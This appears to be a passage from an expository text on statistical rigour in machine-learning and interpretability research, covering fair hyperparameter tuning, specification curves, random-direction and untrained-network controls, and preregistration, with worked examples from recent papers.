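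Some researchers now tune the baseline more than their own method. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained SDFT at five or six learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and compared each result with a single run of its own method, GCD. This guards against the objection that SDFT did badly only because of its learning rate, but SDFT's other settings stayed fixed. Joshi and colleagues say one of these, the speed at which the teacher follows the student, is important for getting the best results from SDFT.

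### What counts as equal tuning

Even when a comparison gives every method the same settings, the result can depend on which settings they share. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on ToolUse, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32, the model lost most of what it had learned about chemistry under SFT but not under SDFT. In their ToolUse experiment at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the two methods differed by less than a point on earlier abilities. A researcher could therefore report that SDFT prevents forgetting or that it hardly matters, depending on the shared learning rate. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that giving a new optimizer AdamW's settings can also put it at an unfair disadvantage.

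Using the same learning rate for every method does less harm when the methods rank the same at other rates. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety training survives later harmless fine-tuning, varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Every method became less robust as the rate rose, but their order remained stable. The sweep was needed to show that the benchmark can compare methods at one fixed rate. The scores at that rate still don't measure how much safety a model would lose at another.

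*Navigating LLM Valley* recommends comparable tuning budgets instead. This lets each method use settings that suit it, but the budget could mean the number of runs or the amount of computing. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, because SDFT has one more setting to choose, and they acknowledge that this favours SDFT. They also estimate that training with SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computing per run, so training during its search used almost four times as much in total. With equal computing, SDFT could have tried far fewer settings.

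Giving every method the same number of runs also favours methods with few settings. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) tested 100 configurations of each of four optimizers, which had between three and seven settings to tune. Trying three values of every setting takes 27 runs with three settings and 2,187 with seven, so 100 runs cover the smaller space much better. The comparison is fair if the claim is about what a method achieves in 100 runs, but it doesn't show which method is better at its best. The study therefore plots the best result expected from each optimizer for every number of configurations from 1 to 100, so readers can look up the number they can run.

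A comparison between two methods with equal tuning budgets can still be unfair if the researcher tunes one for the new task and the other for a balance of learning and forgetting. Joshi and colleagues were right to avoid this by applying the same selection rule to both methods. The choice of rule should depend on who will use the result.

A company that tests earlier abilities before releasing a model can use the joint rule, so the small gaps on chemistry and ToolUse may be the relevant ones for it. Many companies test only the task they care about. Results from settings chosen on the new task alone better predict what those companies will see, and SDFT's main advantage for them is that it tolerates a wider range of learning rates before forgetting becomes severe. A comparison that tunes both methods for retention mostly hides this advantage. The original 15.96% attack success rate on Dolly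 still matters for the same reason. It is perhaps a fair estimate of what happens when someone uses the default settings and never checks, though it is a poor estimate of how safe fine-tuning can be.

### When a lower learning rate does more damage

Lowering the learning rate is not always the safer choice, though the results from Kim, Joshi and their colleagues might suggest it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) provides a counterexample. It trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning and tested the model on mathematics, instruction following and the helpfulness of its answers to factual questions.

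| Learning rate and epochs | AIME 2024 | Instruction following | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.7% | 64.2% | 94.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 44.3% | 54.3% | 79.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 28.7% | 40.5% | 61.6% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵, two epochs | 39.0% | 41.6% | 63.6% |

The lower rate taught the model less mathematics and did more damage to its other abilities. A second epoch closed much of the gap in mathematics but very little of the gap in other abilities. One possible reason is that the model had only half learned a new style of answer, and that this is worse than either the old style or the new one. The starting model may also matter, because Qwen3-14B-Base hadn't yet had the instruction training that the models in the other two studies were at risk of losing. Until someone runs the same sweep on both kinds of model, a low learning rate is a sensible first setting, but researchers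 still need to test it on the abilities they want to keep.

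## Reporting the whole sweep

Publishing the result at every setting, not only the chosen one, lets readers see how much the choice mattered. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. For example, people asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres usually guess a greater length than people asked about 500. Psychologists have replicated the effect many times, and Vaccaro tested whether language models show it too.

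The measure was an anchoring index, usually calculated as the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. If the typical estimate for the river is 1,000 kilometres after the low anchor and 2,800 after the high one, and the anchors are 4,500 kilometres apart, the index is 1,800/4,500 = 0.4. Zero means the anchor made no difference, and a negative value means it pushed the estimates away from it. Human studies typically find values from 0.3 to 0.6.

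Vaccaro varied six choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System prompt | Human-like persona, incentive, none | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium, low | 3 |
| Delivery of the anchor | Comparative, embedded, incidental | 3 |
| Question | Five estimation questions | 5 |
| Outliers | Keep, drop | 2 |

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, and a researcher could defend any of them. The results range from strongly negative, through zero, to above 1.0, which is stronger anchoring than people usually show. Depending on the version chosen, a paper could report that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the opposite.

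The full range probably overstates how much typical papers would disagree. Each version covers a single question, while most studies would average over several. Averaging over the five questions would leave 486 versions and presumably a narrower range. Noise also widens the range. If all 2,430 versions had the same true index and independent errors, the highest result would average about 3.5 standard errors above that index and the lowest about 3.5 below. With a standard error of 0.1, the results would span about 0.7.

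Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether anchoring in language models is real. The paper doesn't report the median or the share of positive results, so readers can't tell whether reverse anchoring is common or limited to a few odd versions. Someone else could find out from the public data.

### When a selected subset looks like a robustness check

Papers often repeat a result on several models to reassure readers. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different families and truthfully report human-like anchoring in all of them, even though most of the other versions would give a different result. The simulation has 84 ways to choose three of its nine models and 270 combinations of the other choices, which makes 22,680 possible three-model checks. If each version independently had a one-in-five chance of landing in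 the human range, all three models would land there in about 180 of those checks.

The problem arises even with a few versions. Suppose an effect is equally likely to come out positive or negative in any model. Three models chosen in advance will all show a positive effect 12.5% of the time. A researcher who tests six models will find at least three positive ones to report 66% of the time.

Most of the choices in this simulation concern models and prompts, and none is a layer or a coefficient, but the same method applies directly to those. A steering researcher who has tried 22 layers can report "consistent effects at layers 12, 16 and 20" in the same way, and readers will take it as evidence that the layer hardly matters.

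### Building a multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis runs a study under every reasonable combination of choices. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, divide the work into four steps. For the example of steering a model away from sycophancy, they would look like this:

1. List the choices that could have gone differently, such as the layer, the coefficient, the token that supplies the activations and the way of scoring answers.
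2. Find defensible alternatives for each choice and give the reason for including them.
3. Combine the alternatives and remove combinations that are implausible or make no sense.
4. Run every remaining combination and keep all the results.

Twenty-two layers, five coefficients, three token positions and two scoring methods make 660 combinations. These require only 330 steered runs, because the researcher can score the same answers with both methods.

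Failed runs belong in the results too. In one analysis by Linde and colleagues, some statistical models never finished fitting. The researchers marked these on the plot, then ran every combination ten times to check whether the failures were random. All the failures involved one type of model, and every combination worked at least half the time. The equivalent failure in steering is incoherent text. If a researcher drops the settings that fail the coherence filter and doesn't report it, readers may think steering works over a wider range than it does.

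A specification curve plots the results as points sorted from lowest to highest, usually with confidence intervals. Below the points, a grid has one row for each option, and the marks under each point show which options produced it. If the marks for layers 12 to 16 cluster under the highest scores and the marks for the two scoring methods are spread evenly, the results depend on the layer but not on the scoring method.

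### Median, spread and sign

The median is the result a reader should expect from a typical reasonable setting. The earlier steering vector, which scored 0.80 at layer 14 and 0.50 at the other 21 layers, has a median of 0.50. Another vector might score between 0.60 and 0.80 depending on the layer, with a median of 0.70. A paper on either vector could truthfully report a best score of 0.80, but only the second vector would be likely to help someone who used a different layer.

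The spread of results across settings measures how much the choice of setting matters. The range of the middle half of the results is a better measure of spread than the gap between the highest and lowest, which tends to grow as the researcher tries more settings. Readers also need the standard error at each setting, since some of the spread is noise.

The share of settings with the claimed sign shows how often a researcher would have reached the same qualitative conclusion. If a vector has no effect, about half the settings will favour the claim on average, so a share of 55% is not even weak support. A large share can also mislead when the settings are tested on the same questions. Suppose a useless vector is tested at 110 settings and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8. There is about a one-in-three chance that more than 80% of the settings will favour the claim, because luck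 in the choice of questions shifts most of the scores in the same direction.

Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that had found that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. They tried 144 combinations of analysis choices. Every estimate was positive, and about two thirds were larger than the original. This strongly supports the direction of the effect, at least within the choices they varied.

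Their reanalysis of a study of schoolchildren was less favourable. The original study had found that children who were similarly helpful to others were more likely to spend time together. Of 324 combinations, only 47 gave a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The other 277 didn't necessarily contradict the finding, because many used less data. The original analysis had usable results from 12 classrooms, while the alternatives had between 3 and 12, and fewer classrooms give wider intervals. The share of statistically significant results therefore depends on the sample size as well as the effect, so it can't replace the share of results with the claimed sign.

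### Which settings belong in the sweep

Researchers can object that a multiverse dilutes a real effect with settings that nobody would use. If half the sweep consists of the earliest layers and enormous coefficients, the median may be close to zero even though the method works well at the settings a competent researcher would try. A critic could include such settings to hide a real effect, and so could a company that wants to report that a kind of training does no harm.

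The researcher must have a reason for choosing the range of settings other than that the effect appears there. Simonsohn and colleagues, who developed specification curves, require settings that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. For example, a researcher could exclude late layers because earlier studies found weak steering there, or exclude large coefficients because they fail a coherence filter on separate prompts.

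The spacing of the values also affects the share of settings at which a vector works. Suppose a vector works only with a coefficient of at least 5. If the researcher tries 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, it works at 40% of the settings. If they try 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, it works at 80%. Because the percentage depends on the values tested as well as on the vector, a paper that reports it should always list those values.

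Publishing the whole curve lets readers who disagree about the range remove the settings they reject. In the study of schoolchildren, the choice that mattered most was how to measure the difference between two children's helpfulness. With squared differences, 6 of 162 intervals excluded zero, and with the original absolute differences, 41 of 162 did. Someone who considers squared differences unreasonable can ignore that half of the analysis and will find support in only about a quarter of the remaining intervals.

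### The expected best score

Many users will tune the method themselves, so the median score is too pessimistic for them and the best score from a large sweep is too optimistic. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score after k random trials.

Sort the n scores from a sweep so that v₁ is the lowest and vₙ the highest. If someone draws k of them at random, with replacement, the chance that all k are no higher than vᵢ is (i/n)ᵏ. The expected best score is therefore

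$$E_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that vᵢ is the best of the k draws. Suppose five settings scored 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.72. With one trial, the expected best is their average, 0.576. With five trials, the chance of drawing 0.72 at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the expected best is about 0.676.

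| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0.576 | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.707 |

Now suppose another method scores 0.62 at every setting. It is the better choice only for someone who can run fewer than three trials. Comparing only the best scores, 0.72 and 0.62, would hide this.

Because the draws are with replacement, the formula treats the five settings as a sample from a larger space. Someone who tried each of the five once would be certain to find the 0.72. The formula can't predict a score above the highest one observed, so five runs can't show what 50 would achieve. It also doesn't remove selection bias. If 0.72 was partly luck, the expected best is too high as well. The expected best also depends on the range the researcher drew the trials from.

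### When two searches give opposite conclusions

In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed that the range of hyperparameter values searched can change the outcome of a comparison. They trained an image classifier with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule that moves every weight against its gradient. SGD did better when they repeated an earlier study's search, which tried several learning rates but kept Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned Adam's ε setting, the two performed about equally well.

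Adam divides each update by an estimate of the gradient's recent size, plus ε, a constant, usually small, that prevents division by zero. In a later experiment, Cooper and colleagues searched values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². A constant that large is so much larger than the estimate that Adam stops rescaling each weight's update individually and behaves almost like SGD with momentum, a standard variant that averages recent gradients. Whether Adam can match SGD therefore depends partly on whether Adam with such a large ε still counts as Adam.

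Statistical tests don't solve the problem, since the difference in the first search was significant. A test accounts for random variation within a search, but researchers choose the search range themselves. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead the researcher. It can run any permitted search with any random seed and delete the results it dislikes, but its expected running time can't exceed a budget t. If the demon could make the researcher conclude either that SGD is better or that it isn't, the researcher shouldn't trust either conclusion.

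Their defence is to accept a conclusion p only if the demon couldn't have produced its opposite. In their notation,

$$B_*\,p\;\equiv\;B\,p\;\wedge\;\neg\Diamond_t\,B\,\neg p.$$

Here B p means that an ordinary researcher would conclude p from the results, and ◇ₜ means that some permitted strategy could bring something about within the budget. The cautious researcher, B\*, concludes p only if the ordinary researcher does and no permitted strategy within the budget would have led that researcher to conclude the opposite.

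Nobody can run every permitted search, so Cooper and colleagues give a version for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

$$R\ge\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}},$$

where γ limits how much the permitted search ranges can differ. Specifically, no setting may be more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted search as under another. Take groups of ten trials and a demon with time for 1,000. If γ is 0.1, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials, which is far fewer than the demon has. If γ is 1, they need almost 15,000. The guarantee is affordable only when people already nearly agree on where to search.

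For their own experiment, they relaxed the rule. They ran 200 trials for each optimizer, repeatedly drew small samples from the results, and recorded how often the majority in a sample supported each conclusion. In 78.8% of 10,000 repetitions, the majority supported the conclusion that SGD was not better than Adam. They would accept that conclusion if they required 75% agreement, but would conclude nothing if they required 80%. The required level is another choice to fix before seeing the results.

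The defence protects against inconsistent conclusions but doesn't guarantee true ones. It still helps readers interpret comparisons in alignment research. In the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, for example, the winner changed with the limit on forgetting, so a reader who considers both limits reasonable shouldn't declare a winner.

### When the finding is a circuit

A specification curve needs a single number for each setting, but a circuit is a set of connections between model components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers looked for circuits in three small language models, using three simple tasks, such as completing a date with a later year.

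They first kept the method fixed and changed the data. For each circuit, they redrew the examples 100 times with replacement and repeated the search. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.799. The paper tentatively suggests an overlap of 0.8 under redrawn data as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average of 0.561 is well below that.

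They then kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings, such as how it approximates the effect of each connection and whether it combines scores by their sum or median. They ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. On the date task, the lowest overlap was 0.086, between a circuit with 10 connections and the central one with 28, which shared only three.

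The usual measure of a circuit's quality, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, wouldn't have revealed this. It was 0.19 or 0.20 for six of the seven configurations on the date task. A researcher could therefore publish any of the six and report nearly the same score, but the choice would change which parts of the model appear to perform the task.

The lowest overlap on any task, 0.071, is less informative. On that task, the model has to work out who receives an object in a sentence. The outputs of all seven circuits differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs, so none of the circuits explained its behaviour well, and there is little reason to expect them to overlap. On the third task, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, every overlap was above 0.5. Reporting the overlap for each task is therefore more useful than reporting only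 the worst case.

### Running the same sweep on a control

A stable result can still be an artefact of the method. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should likewise run their methods on systems where there is nothing to find.

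Suppose that the real model gives a score of T and that a researcher repeats the analysis on B controls. The p value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least } T}{B+1}.$$

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 controls, it is 0.0099.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. The researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, at every layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but the test couldn't distinguish any of them from probes on the random copies. When the probes instead had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers of the trained model did better than those on the random copies.

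The result means that a high probe score isn't evidence that the model learned to represent sentiment. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about which words a review contains, and words such as "terrible" are often enough for a probe to predict sentiment. The trained model may still contain information about sentiment.

Different controls answer different questions:

| Control | What it keeps | What a higher real score suggests |
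|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | The model, layer and strength of the push | This direction matters, and not only the size of the push |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the search | The activations carry information about the labels |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input text | Training added something that the probe can read |

Researchers can also keep part of the trained model. In an experiment on whether a small model represents geography, the researchers kept its word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the first layer, and randomised the later layers. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than this control, so the trained layers added geographical information,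 but much of the information was already in the embeddings.

When a paper reports the best result of a sweep, the researcher should run the same sweep on each control. If they chose the best of 110 settings for the real vector, they should also run all 110 with each random direction and record that direction's best score. The study of evaluation awareness tested random directions only at the real vector's best setting, which favours the real vector.

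Random directions can have surprisingly large effects. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) tested a published jailbreak defence that steers a model with 25 SAE features. They measured how often the model responded safely to 404 disguised harmful requests.

| Steering | Length of the vector | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
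| All 25 features | 3.19 | 88.7% |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 77.5% |
| 21 of the features | 2.04 | 91.1% |
| Random direction | 2.04 | 63.0% |

A random direction of the same length produced 70% of the gain from all 25 features, but only 30% of the gain from the 21. Without this control, both versions of the defence would have looked like strong evidence that the chosen features matter. The comparisons are still rough, because random directions differ in their effects. A random direction elsewhere in the paper gave only 56.7% safe responses, so a fair control would average over many random directions.

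The paper's own method did only slightly better than its control on mathematics problems. Lin and colleagues selected the features that depend on the widest stretch of preceding text, and steering with them raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.1%. Random sets of features of the same size raised it to 90.1%, so most of the gain did not come from the selection rule. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and report that the method did not beat an unsteered model in two other model families.

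### Disclosing the values tried

The same paper, from August 2026, is a good model for disclosure. Its supplement lists the settings that varied during development, the range tried, the value used and the reason. These are some of the rows:

| Setting | Values tried | Value used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text examined | 8 to 2,048 tokens | 64 or 128 | The measure had roughly levelled off |
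| Examples per feature | 8 to 60 | 32 or 60 | Stable estimates |
| Share of features steered | 5%, 10%, 20% | All three | None needed |
| Steering strength | 1.05 to 5 | Varies by experiment | Largest value that caused no new failures on pilot problems |
| Sampling temperature | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | Recommended for the model |

The column of reasons is the most useful part. It shows that Lin and colleagues chose only the steering strength by looking at performance, and they add that the pilot problems were separate from the ones they reported. Readers can therefore see which setting might have introduced selection bias and how the researchers guarded against it, which they couldn't learn from a list of final values.

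The disclosure still has gaps. The main text gives a different rule for the steering strength, which is to use the value that performed best on the pilot problems, and the two rules could give different values. The table has no row for the layer, although the paper reports steering results at several layers. The detailed table of those results contains only part of the full sweep, selected to support the paper's two main claims. It includes unfavourable results, but readers can't use it to calculate the sweep's median or draw a complete specification curve.

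### The cost of a full sweep

Listing the values tried takes almost no effort, but running every combination can take a lot of compute. Lin and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) for their whole project. One steered run on their mathematics benchmark took around four hours on three or four processors. Running 110 settings would therefore take between 1,300 and 1,800 GPU-hours, more than the whole project used, and repeating the sweep on 20 random directions would take another 26,000 to 35,000.

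Other sweeps need much less compute, so limited compute is a poor excuse for reporting only one setting. A steering test with 50 multiple-choice questions needs one letter per answer, so 110 settings require only 5,500 letters. Probes need even less compute, because a researcher can save the activations once and reuse them for every layer, penalty and set of shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several controls need no more than one extra pass through the model.

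When a full sweep would take too much compute, researchers can run a random sample of the combinations. A sample of 100 estimates the share of settings with the claimed sign to within about 10 percentage points, whether the full multiverse has 2,430 combinations or a million. Sampling is less reliable for claims that an effect is absent, because a random sample of 100 will miss a harmful effect that occurs at 1% of the settings 37% of the time. Ranking layers by separability also reduces the number of runs, but it selects good layers and so can't show what happens at typical ones.

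Linde and colleagues recommend a small multiverse that covers only the most important choices. They recognise that deciding which choices are important gives the researcher another degree of freedom, since someone who has already seen the results could leave out the choice that reverses them, so they advise preregistering the combinations before running any of them.

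## Fixing settings in advance by preregistration

A preregistration is a dated document in which researchers record their hypotheses, settings and analysis before they see the data that will test them. Someone planning a steering experiment rarely knows which layer or coefficient to write down without trying some first, so the usual procedure separates exploring from testing:

1. Split the data into a discovery set and a held-out set.
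2. Explore freely on the discovery set, with as many layers, coefficients and metrics as seem useful.
3. Write down the chosen settings, the metric, the rules for excluding data, and a pass mark (the result that will count as success).
4. Store the document where nobody can change it unnoticed.
5. Run the test once on the held-out set and report the result, whether or not it passes.

An ordinary test set guards against a setting that did well by luck, but it leaves other choices open. After seeing the results, a researcher who had hoped for 32 out of 50 on sycophancy could still switch metrics, drop the questions about politics, or decide that 29 was encouraging. Preregistration fixes these choices too, and commits the researcher to reporting a failure.

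A held-out set can be used as a test only once. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe failed its preregistered test on 293 pairs of examples. The researchers then treated the test data as used up and ruled out using it to choose new methods.

### Six frozen documents on sign errors

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, applied this procedure to sign errors, in which a language model solving a mathematics problem writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, but does everything else correctly. They wanted to know which layers determine the sign and whether steering at those layers can change it. They tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, computing determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrating by parts.

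The researchers used a discovery set of 1,000 solutions, some correct and some with a sign error, to choose the layers, a direction that separates minus from plus, and the pass marks. The held-out set had 2,253 new solutions. For each one, they replayed the model's own text up to the sign in question and measured or changed the activations there.

Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they froze six documents, one for each model and a second for Llama's integration by parts. Each freeze was a git commit, a saved version in a code repository, containing the document, the held-out solutions, and the list of layers carried over from the discovery data. Committing the solutions prevented anyone from later swapping inconvenient cases for better ones.

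Each document contained six predictions. Agarwal and colleagues expected steering to work in most models but fail in Phi-4, so a null result in Phi-4 counts as a success.

| Prediction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides the sign in late layers | Held | Held | Near miss | Near miss | Held |
| The chosen layers push towards the sign the model writes | Held | Held | Near miss | Held | Held |
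| One direction separates minus from plus (Phi: a different test) | Held | Missed | Near miss | Held | Held |
| Removing the sign signal weakens the model's preference for the sign it wrote (Phi: little effect) | Held | Held | Near miss | Held | Held |
| Interventions on correct answers have the stated effect (Phi: tested on errors) | Held | Held | Not scored | Held | Held |
| Steering changes wrong signs, and a random direction doesn't (Phi: neither does) | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |

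That makes 23 of 29. The main finding also looks solid. In all ten combinations of model and task, at least 70% of the clear errors peaked in the last quarter of the network. But steering at the strongest setting changed from 4% to 93% of the held-out errors in which the model had written a minus sign. Almost all of Phi's signs were set late, and it was the hardest model to steer. Steering along a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 errors across both sets.

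In Qwen, the direction separated minus from plus at layer 79, but Agarwal and colleagues had preregistered layers 75 and 78, where the order was reversed, so their prediction failed. Without the preregistration, they could have reported layer 79 and called the prediction confirmed.

### Pass marks that changed between models

Agarwal and colleagues ran the models in sequence and used lessons from the earlier ones to set sensible pass marks for the later ones. They argue that this leaked nothing because they froze each model's preregistration document before they had any held-out results for that model. This is true for each model individually, but the pass marks ended up so different that the five scorecards are hard to combine.

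| Model | Frozen | Share of errors decided late: mark, then result | Share of errors steering changed: mark, then result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 31 August | At least 60%; 79.2% | None set; 43.6% |
| Qwen | 31 August | At least 60%; 61.2% | None set; 24.0% |
| Gemma | 13 September | At least 50% on each task; 42.9% and 39.7% | At least 5%; 27.3% |
| Mistral | 14 September | At least 40% and 60%; 52.1% and 55.7% | At least 20%; 57.5% |
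| Phi | 15 September | At least 80% and 95%; 94.7% and 92.2% | At most 10%; 4.1% |

(Where a cell gives two figures, the first is for determinants and the second for integration. The steering figures are for determinants.)

The cut-off for "late" also differed between models. It was about three quarters of the way through most models but 90% of the way through Gemma. With the three-quarters cut-off that the main text uses for every model, 72% of Gemma's clear determinant errors count as late, so Gemma's near miss is due in large part to the choice of cut-off.

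The scoring rules varied too. Mistral and Phi both passed the first prediction on determinants and narrowly failed it on integration, but Mistral's result counts as a near miss and Phi's as confirmed, because Phi's document pooled the two tasks. Qwen's reversed direction counts as a miss, while a similar reversal in Gemma counts as a near miss. Llama's steering prediction, one of the 23, was added later, and the paper labels it exploratory. Leaving it out and scoring Phi by Mistral's rule would give 21 of 28, which is close to the original result, but these inconsistencies mean that "23 of 29" isn't a success rate in any strict sense.

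The prediction about Phi is less risky than it sounds, because the same steering had changed only 2 of 91 errors on the discovery data. Agarwal and colleagues were probably predicting that a model they knew to resist steering would keep resisting it. The held-out test confirms that the resistance wasn't luck, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it from the location of the layers. Agarwal and colleagues say that location can't identify which model will resist.

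### Claims the record ruled out

A preregistered prediction is most useful when the result is interesting but wrong. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, studied SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy measures how far a direction rotates, per unit of area, as it moves around a small loop in a plane of activation space. Richards predicted more holonomy in planes built from two active features than in planes built from one active and one inactive feature.

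The frozen plan required a difference of at least 25%, or log 1.25 = 0.223 on the scale of the analysis. The prediction would be corroborated if the whole 95% interval lay above 0.223 and falsified if it all lay below. The result would be inconclusive if the interval included 0.223. The estimate was −0.294, with a 95% interval from −0.440 to −0.149, so the prediction was falsified. Active features had about 26% less holonomy, a difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

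Without a record of the original prediction, Richards could have presented the reversed result as what the theory predicted. A possible justification was that a model may behave more smoothly along directions it uses strongly. The paper offers this only as one of several possible explanations.

The record is better evidence that the prediction failed than that active features have materially less holonomy. The interval runs from a 14% reduction to a 36% one, so the same 25% rule, applied in the other direction, would return "inconclusive". Freezing the method for measuring holonomy also can't establish what the measurement means. After the freeze, Richards found that distortion in the measurement was associated with about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane.

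Modgil's *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports three preregistered studies of small networks trained on simulated fluid flow. In the second and third, the software would not load the test data until the preregistration was committed and unmodified. None of the three studies fully passed, and for each near success there was a tempting way to count it as a pass.

| Study | Rule fixed in advance | Result | Claim available without the rule |
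|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network that predicts the flow beats an untrained one on at least 3 of 5 quantities, including one about the geometry of vortices | 3 of 5, but not that one | "Partially supported", by dropping the required quantity |
| 2 | A common regulariser lowers the prominence of a physical quantity by at least 0.20 in both types of network | 0.338 and 0.149 | Success in both, by using the networks from the exploratory stage (0.262 for the second type) |
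| 3 | Two properties can be steered in at least 4 of 5 new networks | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5, by picking the better of two search rules for each network |

The required quantity in the first study proved a good safeguard, because without it a network trained on physically meaningless dynamics would also have passed. In the third study, the two search rules for finding a steerable direction each worked in three of the five networks, and at least one of them worked in every network. The verdict there is still weak evidence either way, because a method that truly works in 80% of networks would succeed in fewer than four out of five about a quarter of the time.

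Researchers can also record how confident they are. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied model merging, which adds the weight changes from two fine-tuned models to one base model in the hope of combining their skills. The question was whether a common measure of interference between the two changes explains why merged models fail. Zhu made fourteen predictions in the original study, of which 7 held, 4 failed and 3 were split. These are four of them:

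| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the interference works better than pushing the same distance in other directions | 65% | Held |
| One pair of tasks generates 1.3 to 2 times as much interference as another | 70% | Failed (1.02 to 1.15 times) |
| Plain prompts generate more interference than prompts in an instruction template | 60% | Failed (the reverse) |
| Each layer mostly passes on interference, and generates only 4% to 8% itself | High | Split (12.6% on average) |

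"Split" means the general claim held but a more specific part of it, usually a number, failed. Counting splits as failures gives seven failures. The stated confidences were still reasonable. Ten predictions had a numerical confidence, averaging 60%, so about six should have held. Five did, and one was split.

Zhu reported the reversal as a failure and fixed new predictions in advance to test what it seemed to imply. Without the preregistration record, a paper could have described the seven successes as what the theory predicted and the reversal as a discovery.

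A prediction can hold for the wrong reason. Zhu predicted that unusual pairs of tasks would produce about as much interference as ordinary ones, and they did. A later check found that 75% to 90% of the measured interference was rounding error from low-precision arithmetic, which is about the same for every pair.

### Dates, amendments and deviations

Preregistration works only if the document was written before the experiments were run. *The Quine Test* (2026) describes its timestamps as version-control timestamps with no external registry, and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on local file dates and hashes. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not when it was recorded. Anyone can set the date on a git commit, and the owner of a private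 repository can rewrite its history before making it public. Both papers disclose what kind of records they have, but readers still have to take the dates on trust. A public registry, such as the one run by the Open Science Framework (OSF), provides an independent date with little extra work.

Even a reliable date can't show that the researchers hadn't already run the test. Agarwal and colleagues needed the held-out solutions on disk to commit them, so they had them when they froze each document, and a secret trial run would have left no trace in the commit. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, point to a stricter design by Thomas and colleagues, who confirm a result on the first eligible model released after the plan, which nobody could have tested when the plan was written.

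Preregistered plans sometimes change before the experiment. Richards found that the variance used to choose the sample size came from the wrong point in the model, corrected it using only pilot data set aside for such purposes, and froze the plan again. An amendment like this does no harm, because nobody has seen the results it could be chosen to favour. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew one of the pass marks for Gemma on the day they set it, and say they did so before any measurement. Readers can check the order of the two commits but not what happened between them.

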